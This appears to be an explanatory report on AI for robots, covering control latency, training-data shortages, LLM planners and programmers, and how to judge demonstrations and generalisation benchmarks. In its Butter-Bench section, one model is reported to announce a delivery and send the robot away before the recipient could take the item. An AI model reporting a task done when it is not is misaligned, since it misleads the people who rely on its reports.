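ROBOTERA (2026) reports that a robot using GR00T 2 and the company's own hands struck a match, lit a lamp with it and put the match in water in 75 per cent of attempts. The people who gave the demonstrations wore an exoskeleton that recorded the force at their fingertips. The result therefore supports Brooks's view of which data to collect, but counts against his view of how long it would take to collect and use the data. It comes from a press release that omits the number of attempts and how long each took.

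Brooks seems to be right that touch or force data makes a large difference when parts come into contact, but wrong that robots can do nothing dexterous without it. His ten-year forecast is still unsettled, and it depends more on how reliably robots can do a task than on whether they can do it at all. A policy that fits 70 of 100 brackets fails 3,000 times in 10,000, while the factory owners described by Samsung's Kris Hauser want at most one failure in 10,000.

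## What language models in data centres can and cannot do for a robot

The policies that move today's robots are far smaller than the language models that write software and prove theorems, which run on racks of chips in data centres. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, has just under 5 billion adjustable weights. A robot with an internet connection can use one of the larger models, but so far this has helped most with planning tasks and writing software, and least with the movements themselves. The large model's answers arrive too late to guide a moving hand, and its training text contains little about how hands move.

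### A delay budget

Every correction a robot makes is late by the sum of several delays. *SLIM* (2025) measured these delays on a four-legged robot that carries an arm and exchanges data with a laptop.

| Stage | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Reading the motor sensors | about 3 |
| Getting an image from the camera | 30 to 40 |
| Network between robot and laptop | 0.2 by cable, about 5 by Wi-Fi, with spikes to 100 |
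| Larger network, which chooses the movement | 20 to 40 |
| Smaller network, which drives the motors | about 5 |

Over a cable, a new image therefore affects the motors after about 55 to 85 milliseconds. That is too slow for the motors, which this robot updates every 20 milliseconds. The smaller network is fast enough because it works from the joint readings, which takes about 8 milliseconds in all, while the larger one revises the goal ten times a second. Wi-Fi usually fits within the 20 milliseconds too, but a spike to 100 milliseconds makes the robot miss five updates in a row.

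A model in a data centre is slower still. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on the first models of that name, engineers cut the response time of the large vision-language model from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, using a smaller model trained to imitate it. The whole path from camera to movement takes about 250. The robot makes a new movement every 20 milliseconds, so the information behind each movement is out of date by

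steps late = delay ÷ time per movement = 250 ÷ 20 ≈ 12 movements

Action chunks hide this delay. The cloud model does the heavy computing, and a small program on the robot turns the result into a dozen or so movements and carries them out while the next result is on its way. The motion looks smooth, but the robot is working from an old picture until the next result arrives. The network alone can cause much of the lag. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) puts network delays at 30 to 100 milliseconds for robots that move every 10 to 20 milliseconds, so each delay lasts one to ten movements.

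A robot's reaction time matters when it touches something. Suppose the hand from the bracket example comes down at 50 millimetres a second and catches the edge of a pin, and the arm and fixture together push back with 10 newtons for every millimetre of further travel. If the robot takes 250 milliseconds to react, it moves another 12.5 millimetres and presses with 125 newtons, about the weight of a 13-kilogram load. If it reacts in one millisecond, it presses with only half a newton. Real arms slow down before contact and limit their force, but only because a controller on the robot checks the joints hundreds of times a second. A distant data centre cannot do this checking, because light in an optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A control loop that runs 1,000 times a second could therefore use a computer at most 100 kilometres away, even if the computer answered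 instantly.

Moderate delay did little harm in the simulated tasks with moving objects described in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026). The completion rate stayed near 88 per cent until the delay reached five times the shortest one tested, then fell to 52 per cent at ten times and 28 per cent at twenty. The shortest delay was that of a model that picks the next phase of a task from a fixed list in a single pass. Delays of ten to twenty times that length represent a model that writes out its answer piece by piece, as a chatbot does.

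A large model can sometimes steer an arm directly if the task is slow, because a part lying on a bench stays where it is while the model computes. Wang and colleagues' simulated tube-fitting test with GPT-6 Astra shows that a general-purpose model can work out useful movements. But a simulator can pause while the model computes, whereas a real bracket that starts to slip will keep moving.

### Planning slowly and moving quickly

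Many developers deal with the delay by running separate networks at different speeds. Figure, the robot maker that staged the parcel contest, explains in *Helix* that vision-language models are "general, but not fast", while ordinary robot policies are fast but not general. Its first Helix model therefore had two networks. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third, added for balance and contact. The sizes of the upper two networks are those of the original Helix.

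| Network | Weights | Updates a second | Work in the bracket job |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 billion | 7 to 9 | Takes the images and the instruction, and sets a goal such as seating the bracket |
| System 1 | 80 million | 200 | Turns the goal, the cameras and the touch sensors into a target for every joint |
| System 0 | 10 million | 1,000 | Moves the joints towards those targets and keeps the robot upright |

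System 2 stores its goal as a list of numbers in shared memory. Every 5 milliseconds, System 1 combines the current list with the newest camera images and sends joint targets, without waiting for System 2. The goal stays the same for about 25 of these steps, but System 1 can still react if the bracket slips in the meantime because its images are up to date.

The goal is always slightly out of date, so Figure trained System 1 with the same lag. In each training example, System 2 received an older image than System 1, and the gap matched the one on the real robot. System 0 learned separately, from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and from practice in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

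In Figure's video of the combined system, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in the right order without help. The video shows a single successful run, and the announcement gives no success rate.

Google DeepMind splits the work in a similar way. Its Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps of a task, and a separate VLA carries them out. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the planner works on the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which removes the pauses between steps. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planner finds the right moment in an action with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for deciding when to fetch the next bracket, but a hand moving at 50 millimetres a second travels 48 millimetres in that time, so the planner couldn't time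 when it should stop pushing.

### On the robot or in the cloud

Helix runs entirely on the robot, using two low-power chips. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Parada (2026) introduced it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA). Cloud servers can run a larger model, but a model on the robot keeps working when the connection drops.

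Moving the model from a data centre onto the robot doesn't always make it faster. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*, Google DeepMind's first on-board model took 250 milliseconds to go from perception to action, the same as the cloud-assisted model a few months earlier. It also did worse than the cloud version on the most complex reasoning tasks, but it needed no network.

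That matters because a robot has to cope with the worst delays as well as the average one. *FogROS2-PLR* (2024) proves that a cloud robot can have at most two of three things: a dependable response time, a single server reached by a single path, and ordinary commercial equipment. A robot using ordinary equipment can get dependable responses by sending each request to several servers by different paths and using the first answer. Suppose each path is late once in 100 requests. A robot that asks for a new plan ten times a second makes 288,000 requests in an eight-hour shift. About 2,880 answers come late with one path, about 29 with two independent paths, and fewer than one with three. In practice the paths are rarely independent, because they often share the factory's Wi-Fi.

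Putting everything on one chip inside the robot can instead delay motor control. *Selective ROM Weight Storage* reports that, in tests, a chip that had to finish each language-model computation before serving the motors missed 74 per cent of the motors' regular deadlines. Figure avoids this by running System 1 and System 2 on separate chips.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Faster chips and smaller models will shorten most of these delays. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the bigger obstacle is a shortage of data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) notes that vision-language models became capable by training on text and images that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement, and the internet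 doesn't contain such recordings. The largest set Goldberg knew of held about one year's worth. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

The starting figure of 100,000 years is about right for text. Goldberg credits the conversion to a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. A person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would read about 13 trillion words in that time. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 11 trillion words.

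But this measures reading time, which doesn't translate directly into robot time. An hour of reading is 15,000 words. An hour of robot work at 50 movements a second is 180,000 movements, each with a value for every joint, plus the video. Most of those movements nearly repeat the one before, so the robot hour may contain more new information than the reading hour or much less. Nobody has shown that a robot policy needs as many hours of movement as a language model needs of text. A VLA also starts from a vision-language model already trained on much of the 100,000 years of reading, so it only has to learn the movements. Human learning suggests that far less experience can be enough, since a 40-year-old surgeon has been awake for about 27 years, but people learn in ways that today's policies can't copy.

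Goldberg's rate of collection is already out of date. Zhou and colleagues pooled about 47,000 hours of video and demonstrations, or more than five years, and Nature Will's million hours of human video come to about 114 years. Little of this is robot data in Goldberg's sense, because videos of human hands don't record motor commands. He considers recovering exact finger movements from flat video a grand challenge that nobody will solve in the foreseeable future, but the Qwen team's conversion of hand videos suggests that approximate movements are already useful. Even perfect conversion wouldn't close the 100,000-year gap, since YouTube holds only about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's figure, and much of it doesn't show hands at work. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, Goldberg and Euchner (2026) still treat the shortage of real-world interaction data as the main difference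 between robots and chatbots.

### What a fleet could record

An obvious reply is that 100,000 years is a long time for one robot but not for many. It comes to 876 million hours, and the time a fleet needs is

years = 876,000,000 ÷ (robots × hours a day × 365)

A fleet of 20,000 robots working 20 hours a day would need 6.0 years. China's industry ministry says the country built about that many humanoids in 2025. At the same hours, the 100,000 the ministry expects for 2026 would need 1.2 years, and Shanghai's planned 8,000 would need 15. A fleet of 20,000 working only eight hours a day would also need 15 years.

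The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the robots are already working. If people steered them, 20,000 robots would need 50,000 operators on duty every day, each working eight hours. If the robots worked by themselves, they would have to be useful already, and Goldberg argues that general-purpose robots can't gather this data before they exist. He proposes starting with narrow jobs in which the objects vary but the task doesn't, and making the robots reliable by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning. Waymo's taxis and the parcel sorters of Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, both work this way.

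Hours recorded by a robot working alone also differ from demonstrations, because a policy learns nothing new by imitating its own past movements. The useful parts are the failures, the moments when a person stepped in, and the successes that were quicker than usual, which reinforcement learning can reward. In a fleet that works well, these are a small part of the total. A real fleet's recordings would also be split among competing companies.

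Repetition is the larger discount. Factories already have robots working around the clock, but Goldberg notes that they mostly repeat the same weld or the same coat of paint, and that companies save little of the data. Survey statisticians have a formula for a related problem, the squared error to expect when estimating an average over all factories from a sample of them:

error² = B/m + W/(m·n)

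Here m is the number of factories in the sample, n is the number of hours recorded in each, B measures how much factories differ from one another, and W measures how much the hours within one factory differ. If B and W are both 1, a thousand hours in a single factory give 1.001, while ten hours in each of 100 factories give 0.011, about 90 times less for the same amount of recording. More hours in the same factory shrink only the second term. Training a policy differs from estimating an average, but the difficulty is similar, because a year of work at one bench doesn't show a robot how other benches differ.

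Figure's experience suggests the same. The company trained the original Helix on about 500 hours of varied, teleoperated behaviour, a tiny fraction of 100,000 years, and says the robots then picked up thousands of household items they had never handled before.

Hours of repeated work are more useful when the aim is to do one job reliably, because rare failures turn up only in long records. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels, or roughly 520 an hour. Goldberg says they drop a parcel a few times an hour, which would be a failure rate of around half a per cent. Customers pay for the machines anyway, because a dropped parcel costs little and a person can pick it up. A fleet could therefore plausibly produce very good parcel sorters within the six years of the calculation and still provide little data on seating brackets or stitching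 skin.

### Language models as planners

A robot can fail by choosing the wrong action or by choosing the right one and moving badly, and experiments with language models on real robots help to separate the two. Google DeepMind's July 2026 tests of Gemini Robotics 2 include clear examples of bad movement. The humanoid Apollo, with five-fingered hands, unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but installed one in only 36 per cent, according to Innovation Post. It closed a zip-lock bag in 40 per cent and used a dustpan in 32 per cent. Deciding what to do in these tasks is trivial, so a better planner would hardly have helped. Google says version 2.5 raised success rates by 30 to 100 per cent depending on the task, and a full doubling would bring the rate for installing a light bulb to 72 per cent.

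Companies expect general language models to take over robots' planning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, expects the models to play a growing role in deciding where objects belong and keeping track of a plan. It notes that Musk has described the language model Grok as the future orchestration layer for Optimus.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested that ability alone. The researchers' company, Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms, and asked them to deliver butter in an office. The robot's own software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance, so the model only had to choose actions from a list, such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photograph or sending a message. Six models each tried six tasks, five times per task. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through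 a web page with the same actions, without knowing the tasks or layout beforehand.

| Task | Six models, average success (%) | Three people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the parcels near the exit | 63 | 100 |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 43 | 100 |
| Notice that the recipient isn't at their desk | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10 | 67 |
| Reach the kitchen in legs of at most 4 metres | 20 | 100 |
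| Do the whole errand within 15 minutes | 27 | 100 |

The people averaged 95 per cent and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent. The comparison is a fair measure of judgement because the people and the models had the same robot and the same actions, and most of the failures were failures of judgement. Grok 4 announced a delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Several models chose points in a straight line to the kitchen, through the walls. Small movements were a main weakness of only one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Poor control and poor judgement combined once, when a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and then sent it over the edge.

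The ranking of the models means little, because Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60 per cent on the kitchen task to luck, since repeated failures let the robot drift round a corner. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained specially for reasoning about the physical world, scored 27 per cent, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 per cent. All six models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so 40 per cent is not an estimate of what a planner can do now.

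Sharrock and colleagues also observe that robot companies choose planners much smaller than the best available. Figure's has only 7 billion weights. They conclude that the network that moves the hands is the limit for jobs such as folding clothes or unloading a dishwasher. A production line needs even less planning, because the order of the work is fixed. A better planner would help much more in surgery, where the plan can change in the middle of an operation.

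### Language models as programmers

Language models are much better at writing a robot's software. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them experienced with robots, into two teams and gave each a four-legged robot to program to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Anthropic's language model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the team without it finished six. The team with Claude also took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Its largest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot's sensors, where the other team eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The sample was tiny, with two teams on a single day, and all the participants were used to working with Claude.

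In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with no human programmers. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest in three trials. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181, while the model alone averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds. Both teams were beginners, and a robotics engineer would have been faster. However, less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 had been unable to do the tasks alone.

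The model still couldn't bring the ball home. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball in roughly the right direction, but didn't control the push well enough. The people had brought it home with a hand-held controller, by watching the ball drift and adjusting the next nudge, but neither team could write a program to do it. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote one, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could too with more time and help. None of the tasks required a new policy for the robot's legs, because the robot could already walk.

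Claude has also written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days of largely independent work. That is a far harder intellectual task than nudging a ball, but it suits a language model much better. A proof checker identifies exactly which step is wrong, the theorem doesn't change between attempts, and trying again takes only computing time. With the ball, the program has to correct its course while the ball is still rolling, the camera gives only a rough idea of where the last push went wrong, and somebody has to put the ball back before the next attempt.

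Large models can therefore help most before the robot starts to move, when a slow answer does no harm. Google DeepMind used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon this way for Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Argon turned scenes recorded by real cameras into thousands of simulated trials and helped researchers find out from video why a task had failed. Simulation is still weakest where parts touch, and Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Gemini Robotics 2.5's improvement over the previous version also reflects new demonstrations on real robots and 5,000 hours of touch recordings, so it is unclear how much Argon contributed.

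## Checking whether a skill carries over to new objects, places and robots

A robot that seats brackets well at one bench may fail at the next, and if it does, a better planner or a faster chip won't help a factory much. Researchers call test conditions seen if the training data represented them and unseen if it didn't. An attempt is zero-shot if the robot has had no extra training for that task, place or robot body. The surgery claim depends more on unseen conditions than the factory claim does. A factory can record demonstrations at every workstation before a robot starts there, and can then keep the lighting and parts much the same. A surgical team can't collect demonstrations on a patient before the operation, so the robot always operates on a body that is new to it.

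### Questions to ask about a demonstration

Most people first see a new robot in a video, which proves only that the robot did something once. Seven questions help viewers and readers of papers judge how much more it can do.

1. *Who was controlling the robot?* A claim of autonomy should cover the whole film and not just one scene. Some companies also plan to sell remote help as part of the product. 1X, which is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, will let owners schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.
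2. *Did the company speed up or cut the film?* Running water, falling cloth and people in the background help a viewer judge the speed. A cut can hide a failed grasp, or a person putting an object back.
3. *How many attempts did the company choose from?* A robot that succeeds three times in ten has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of at least one success in ten attempts, so its makers can nearly always get their film. When Figure showed Helix 02 at the dishwasher, The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many attempts the footage had taken.
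4. *Did the robot do the whole task?* Developers sometimes report the average share of steps that a robot completes, which is always at least as high as its success rate on whole tasks. Small acts of help count too. In a film that Figure released in September 2026, a person hands the robot the basket it needs for tidying up, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).
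5. *How many trials were there, and who scored them?* If a robot succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, its true rate usually lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Twelve successes in 20 trials therefore mean 60 per cent, give or take 21 points. Scorers may also favour their own robot, so a careful test hides from them which policy is running. The dataset *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* comes from blind, randomised comparisons of this kind, with 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation.
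6. *What exactly was new?* The object, the lighting, the room, the wording of the instruction, the robot's body and the task itself can each be new or familiar. "Unseen" sometimes refers only to the last stage of training.
7. *How does the same robot do in seen conditions?* Without that score, nobody can tell whether the robot failed because the place was new or because the task is hard anywhere.

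A skill that carries over can still be too slow or too expensive to use. Epoch AI therefore assesses speed, cost and reliability separately from transfer to new places and objects.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure's test of Helix 2.5 is a good case for these questions because the company published its trial counts as well as its film. On 17 September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working there without new training. The aim was to see whether a humanoid could "enter a home it has never seen and immediately get to work".

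Figure tested its policies on familiar chores in 30 new homes, with new objects. It first trained a model on Index, a dataset of human behaviour that paid contributors record and upload through an app. It then fine-tuned that model on demonstrations from other places to make three policies, one each for folding towels, tidying toys and making beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that staff set the test toys, towels and bedding aside before the experiments began, and that an AI model, followed by human reviewers, checked that none of them appeared in the demonstrations. Figure used each policy unchanged in all 30 homes. The scoring was blind, and a trial in which a person had to step in for safety counted as a failure. Between trials, staff scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding afresh instead of restoring a fixed layout.

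For comparison, Figure trained a second set of policies on the same demonstrations but without Index. A post on a Korean developers' forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), lists the counts from Figure's chart.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | Four folded towels in the basket, at most 3 minutes each | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
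| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket, at most 1 minute each | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives the total without Index as 9 per cent, although 35 of 420 is 8.3.

These scores are for long, whole tasks. If each toy were an independent chance to fail, a 40 per cent success rate over 14 toys would mean about 94 per cent per toy (0.40 to the power 1/14), and the same calculation gives 89 per cent per towel. Sunday Robotics, a competitor of Figure that is also developing a home robot, reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1 per cent. But 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) points out that each attempt was a single garment. At that rate, the robot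 would fold four garments in a row about 96 per cent of the time. Sunday's robot still looks much more reliable than Figure's, though the size of the difference also depends on how familiar its clothes and rooms were.

Adcock posted four hours of film, which is far more than robot companies usually release but still only a selection of the trials. In the demonstration that 智东西 describes, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would fill over seven hours.

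The 30 homes were all rentals in one region, which limited their variety, and the reporter from 极客公园 thought they looked like well-lit show homes. The effective sample size for judging how the robot would do in another home is also closer to 30 than to 420, because trials in the same bedroom share a bed, floor and light.

Two people working on competing systems saw the result as bad news for Figure, according to 极客公园. Tony Zhao, Sunday's co-founder and a main developer of the action-chunking method ACT, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and that the robot fails nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoid systems, called the numbers proof that imitation learning can't generalise, arguing that a system that generalises works in a new place every time.

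Zhao's objection holds whatever caused the 183 failures. Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow from these trials, because a policy that fails 44 per cent of the time in unfamiliar homes might fail just as often in familiar ones. The comparison in the table doesn't help, because both sets of policies were tested in unfamiliar homes. The 48-point difference shows how much Index helped, not how much a new home lowers the success rate. The closest thing to a measurement of that drop favours Figure. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 policy on the same task with half as many demonstrations, even though Figure had tested the earlier policy in the place where it collected the training data. If that comparison is fair, much of the 44 per cent failure rate comes from the difficulty of the chores. But it covers one task and compares two different models.

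### Full marks on an old benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare their models. LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, consists of simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm. Nearly every recent model scores near the maximum on it. The best version of Qwen-RobotManip, Alibaba's model, scores 99.2 per cent according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, and π0.5 scores 97.6 per cent.

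These scores are weak evidence of how a policy would perform in new conditions, because LIBERO's demonstrations and test trials come from the same simulated scenes. A policy can succeed by memorising what those scenes look like and what movement follows. The Qwen team trained a version of its model without the pooled manipulation data, and it scored 98.2 per cent on LIBERO. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) reports that pretraining on some 3,000 hours of robot recordings raised the LIBERO score of RhinoVLA, a compact model from the Chinese chip maker Huixi Technology, from 90.0 to 91.8 per cent. Judged by LIBERO alone, large robot datasets would seem nearly worthless.

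LIBERO-Plus leads to a different conclusion. Developers train on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, and the test then changes one thing at a time. The Qwen team reports these success rates, in per cent:

| What changed | π0 | π0.5 | Qwen model without robot pretraining | Best Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| Background | 81.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 99.9 |
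| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 80.8 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| Arrangement of objects | 68.9 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| Camera position | 13.8 | 78.4 | 70.4 | 89.9 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 73.6 | 44.9 | 83.9 |

The model without robot pretraining performs almost as well under different lighting or against a different background, because it starts from a vision-language model that has learned from pictures taken in all sorts of light. It succeeds less than half the time when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, because pictures and text contain nothing about how to move an arm from there. So a company that advertises success "under new lighting" may be advertising success at the easiest kind of novelty. π0, one of the leading models of 2024, scored 94.4 per cent on ordinary LIBERO but nearly always failed when the arm started in a different position.

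Clutter also lowers success rates. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the Qwen team trained models only on tidy scenes with a white background. Adding stray objects to the table reduced success from 71.6 to 24.6 per cent for the model without robot pretraining, but only from 73.2 to 61.3 per cent for the pretrained model. Loose tools beside the fixture on a workbench would presumably have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues' latent interface training, described earlier, targets the same weakness.

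The drop is larger still when all these changes are combined. StarVLA, a model without large-scale robot pretraining, fell from 58.1 per cent in tidy scenes to 10.6 per cent when the background, lighting, clutter and table height all varied. The Qwen report compares the 10.6 with 85.7 instead, but StarVLA reached 85.7 after training that matched the test conditions, so both the training and the test differ between those two figures.

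A robot's response to new wording needs a separate test, because the robot can do the right thing while ignoring the instruction. If a scene with a stapler always meant "press the stapler" in training, the policy may press it whatever the instruction is. The Qwen team therefore built scenes in which several actions are possible. In one, a stapler and a coloured pad are always on the table, and the instruction is sometimes to press the stapler and sometimes to move it onto the pad. Over five such groups of tasks, all with wording that the models hadn't met, Qwen-RobotManip succeeded 72.2 per cent of the time, π0.5 49.6 per cent and StarVLA 29.4 per cent. A video of a robot obeying a spoken command is therefore stronger evidence if the robot also obeys a different command in the same scene.

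### A new robot body

Carrying a skill over to another robot is harder, because arms differ in their joints, reach and grippers. To test this, the Qwen team trained its model on demonstrations from one two-armed robot, the AgileX ALOHA, then ran it in simulation on three others. It succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for π0.5.

The test also varied the background, lighting, clutter and table height, so the 23.9 per cent score doesn't reflect the new body alone. In the nearest comparison, the model scored 61 to 64 per cent on the ALOHA itself, in equally varied scenes and with the same way of commanding the arm. Moving to the new body therefore lowered its score by about 40 points. The same change lowered π0.5's score from 47.9 to 7.5 per cent.

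The three robots were also left out of only the last stage of training. Qwen-RobotManip first learned from pooled data that includes about 500 hours of recordings from real Franka Panda arms, one of the three, and synthetic demonstrations for robots closely related to the other two. The team also matched the hands' starting positions and the camera positions across robots. A factory that bought an entirely new kind of arm would face a harder problem than this test posed.

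Most developers collect some data on the new robot instead of attempting this kind of zero-shot transfer. Huixi's engineers freeze nearly all of RhinoVLA and retrain a small set of weights specific to the robot, using a modest number of real demonstrations. This takes less work than starting again, and a factory with many identical robots has to do it only once for each robot model and task. Still, the need for retraining counts against claims that robots can do anything anywhere. *RDT2*, which presents a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, describes most current systems as working well only in the settings and on the hardware they were trained on.

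### Simulators and shared test robots

Almost all of these figures come from simulation, which is cheap and repeatable but may not match what a real robot does. X Square Robot, a company that builds both robots and policies, lists three faults of simulated benchmarks in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). The simulated world looks and behaves differently from the real one. The tasks are few and mostly involve picking up and putting down objects. Developers can also tune a policy to the test, in the extreme case so that it memorises particular scenes.

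To address the first fault, engineers calibrated X2Real, the company's own benchmark, by adjusting the simulated arms until their movements matched those of the real arms to within millimetres when given the same commands. To address the second, the benchmark includes 44 tasks, from sorting by colour to tool use and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. To address the third, the demonstrations all come from a simulated green-screen booth, while the test trials vary the room, the objects, the instructions and, in some tasks, the gripper.

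The simulated and real scores of a policy trained only on real data had a correlation of 0.84, so the simulated scores account for roughly 70 per cent (0.84 squared) of the variation in the real ones. But scores can be highly correlated and still far apart. The correlation would be 1 even if a robot succeeded half as often in reality as in simulation on every task. X2Real is therefore more useful for finding which tasks a policy is good at than for predicting how often it will succeed in a factory.

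X Square fine-tuned four policies on its data and then tested them. The best one succeeded in 53.9 per cent of trials under conditions it had seen and 34.3 per cent under conditions it had not. Some of the largest drops came in tasks that depend on memory, language or fine movements.

Tests on real robots avoid the problem of simulation, but they are slow and expensive, and laboratories have difficulty repeating each other's results. Services such as RoboChallenge help by running policies from different developers on the same physical robots. Qwen-RobotManip came first among general-purpose models on one RoboChallenge list of tabletop tasks, with a "20% relative improvement" over the previous best. That could be a rise from 50 to 60 per cent or from 10 to 12, so the figure is hard to interpret without the success rates. A fixed list of real tasks will also eventually saturate, as LIBERO did.

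### Is the gap closing?

The Qwen team ran or collected results for three generations of models on the same simulated tests, so the results show how scores have changed since 2024. All scores are success rates in per cent.

| Test | π0 (2024) | π0.5 (2025) | Qwen-RobotManip (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, seen conditions | 94.4 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus, one change at a time | 53.6 | 84.4 | 91.4 |
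| EBench, indoor tasks | 23.6 | 27.1 | 45.6 |
| RoboCasa365, long kitchen tasks absent from training | 0.7 | 1.2 | 14.9 |

Failures on LIBERO-Plus fell from 46 in 100 to fewer than 9 in about two years. Success on long kitchen tasks that the models had never practised rose by a larger factor, but from almost nothing, and the best model still fails at six out of seven. The measured rate of progress in generalisation therefore depends heavily on the test. The figures come from the developers of the newest model, who had an incentive to get the best results from it.

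Scores on real robots are harder to compare. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5 succeeded 94 per cent of the time under unseen conditions and 83 per cent under seen ones. New conditions don't make a task easier, so the unseen trials must have been less demanding in some other way, and the 94 can't be plotted on the same curve as Figure's 56. The trials do show that much of this ability came from two sets of data from other robots. Success under unseen conditions fell to 49 per cent without one set and to 31 per cent without the other.

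Optimists draw on results like that to argue that generalization depends on data. Figure, for example, uses the heading "Generalization is a Data Problem" in *Introducing Index*. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) suggests that data becomes more useful as it becomes more varied. It reports that a model learns little from videos of people until it has trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. After that, the videos nearly doubled its performance in situations that only the human data covered.

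Figure also tested the effect of data quantity by training four models, each on twice as much of Index as the last. The error in predicting the next movement fell steadily with each doubling, and the company's forecast of the largest model's error, based on the smaller runs, was off by only 0.54 per cent of the total change. Steady gains per doubling mean that each further step needs twice as much data as the one before, but Figure is collecting data quickly. The company says people upload 30 minutes of video every second, or 4.9 years a day. At that rate it would take 56 years to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years, or about seven months if Figure achieves the hundredfold increase it is aiming for. That would still be human video, without the motor commands that Goldberg counts.

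Sceptics point out that success rates still fall in a new setting every time someone measures them properly. The best policy on X2Real loses a third of its successes, and Qwen-RobotManip loses more than half on a new robot body. 极客公园 reports that some practitioners suspect a deeper limit. A policy that has learned to match images with movements may keep repeating a movement that isn't working, whereas a general model such as GPT-6 can try something, look at the result and change its approach. Helix 2.5 provides some evidence against this, since in unfamiliar homes it stepped back to find a better position and walked round a bed to straighten a fold. According to Market Business News, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved.

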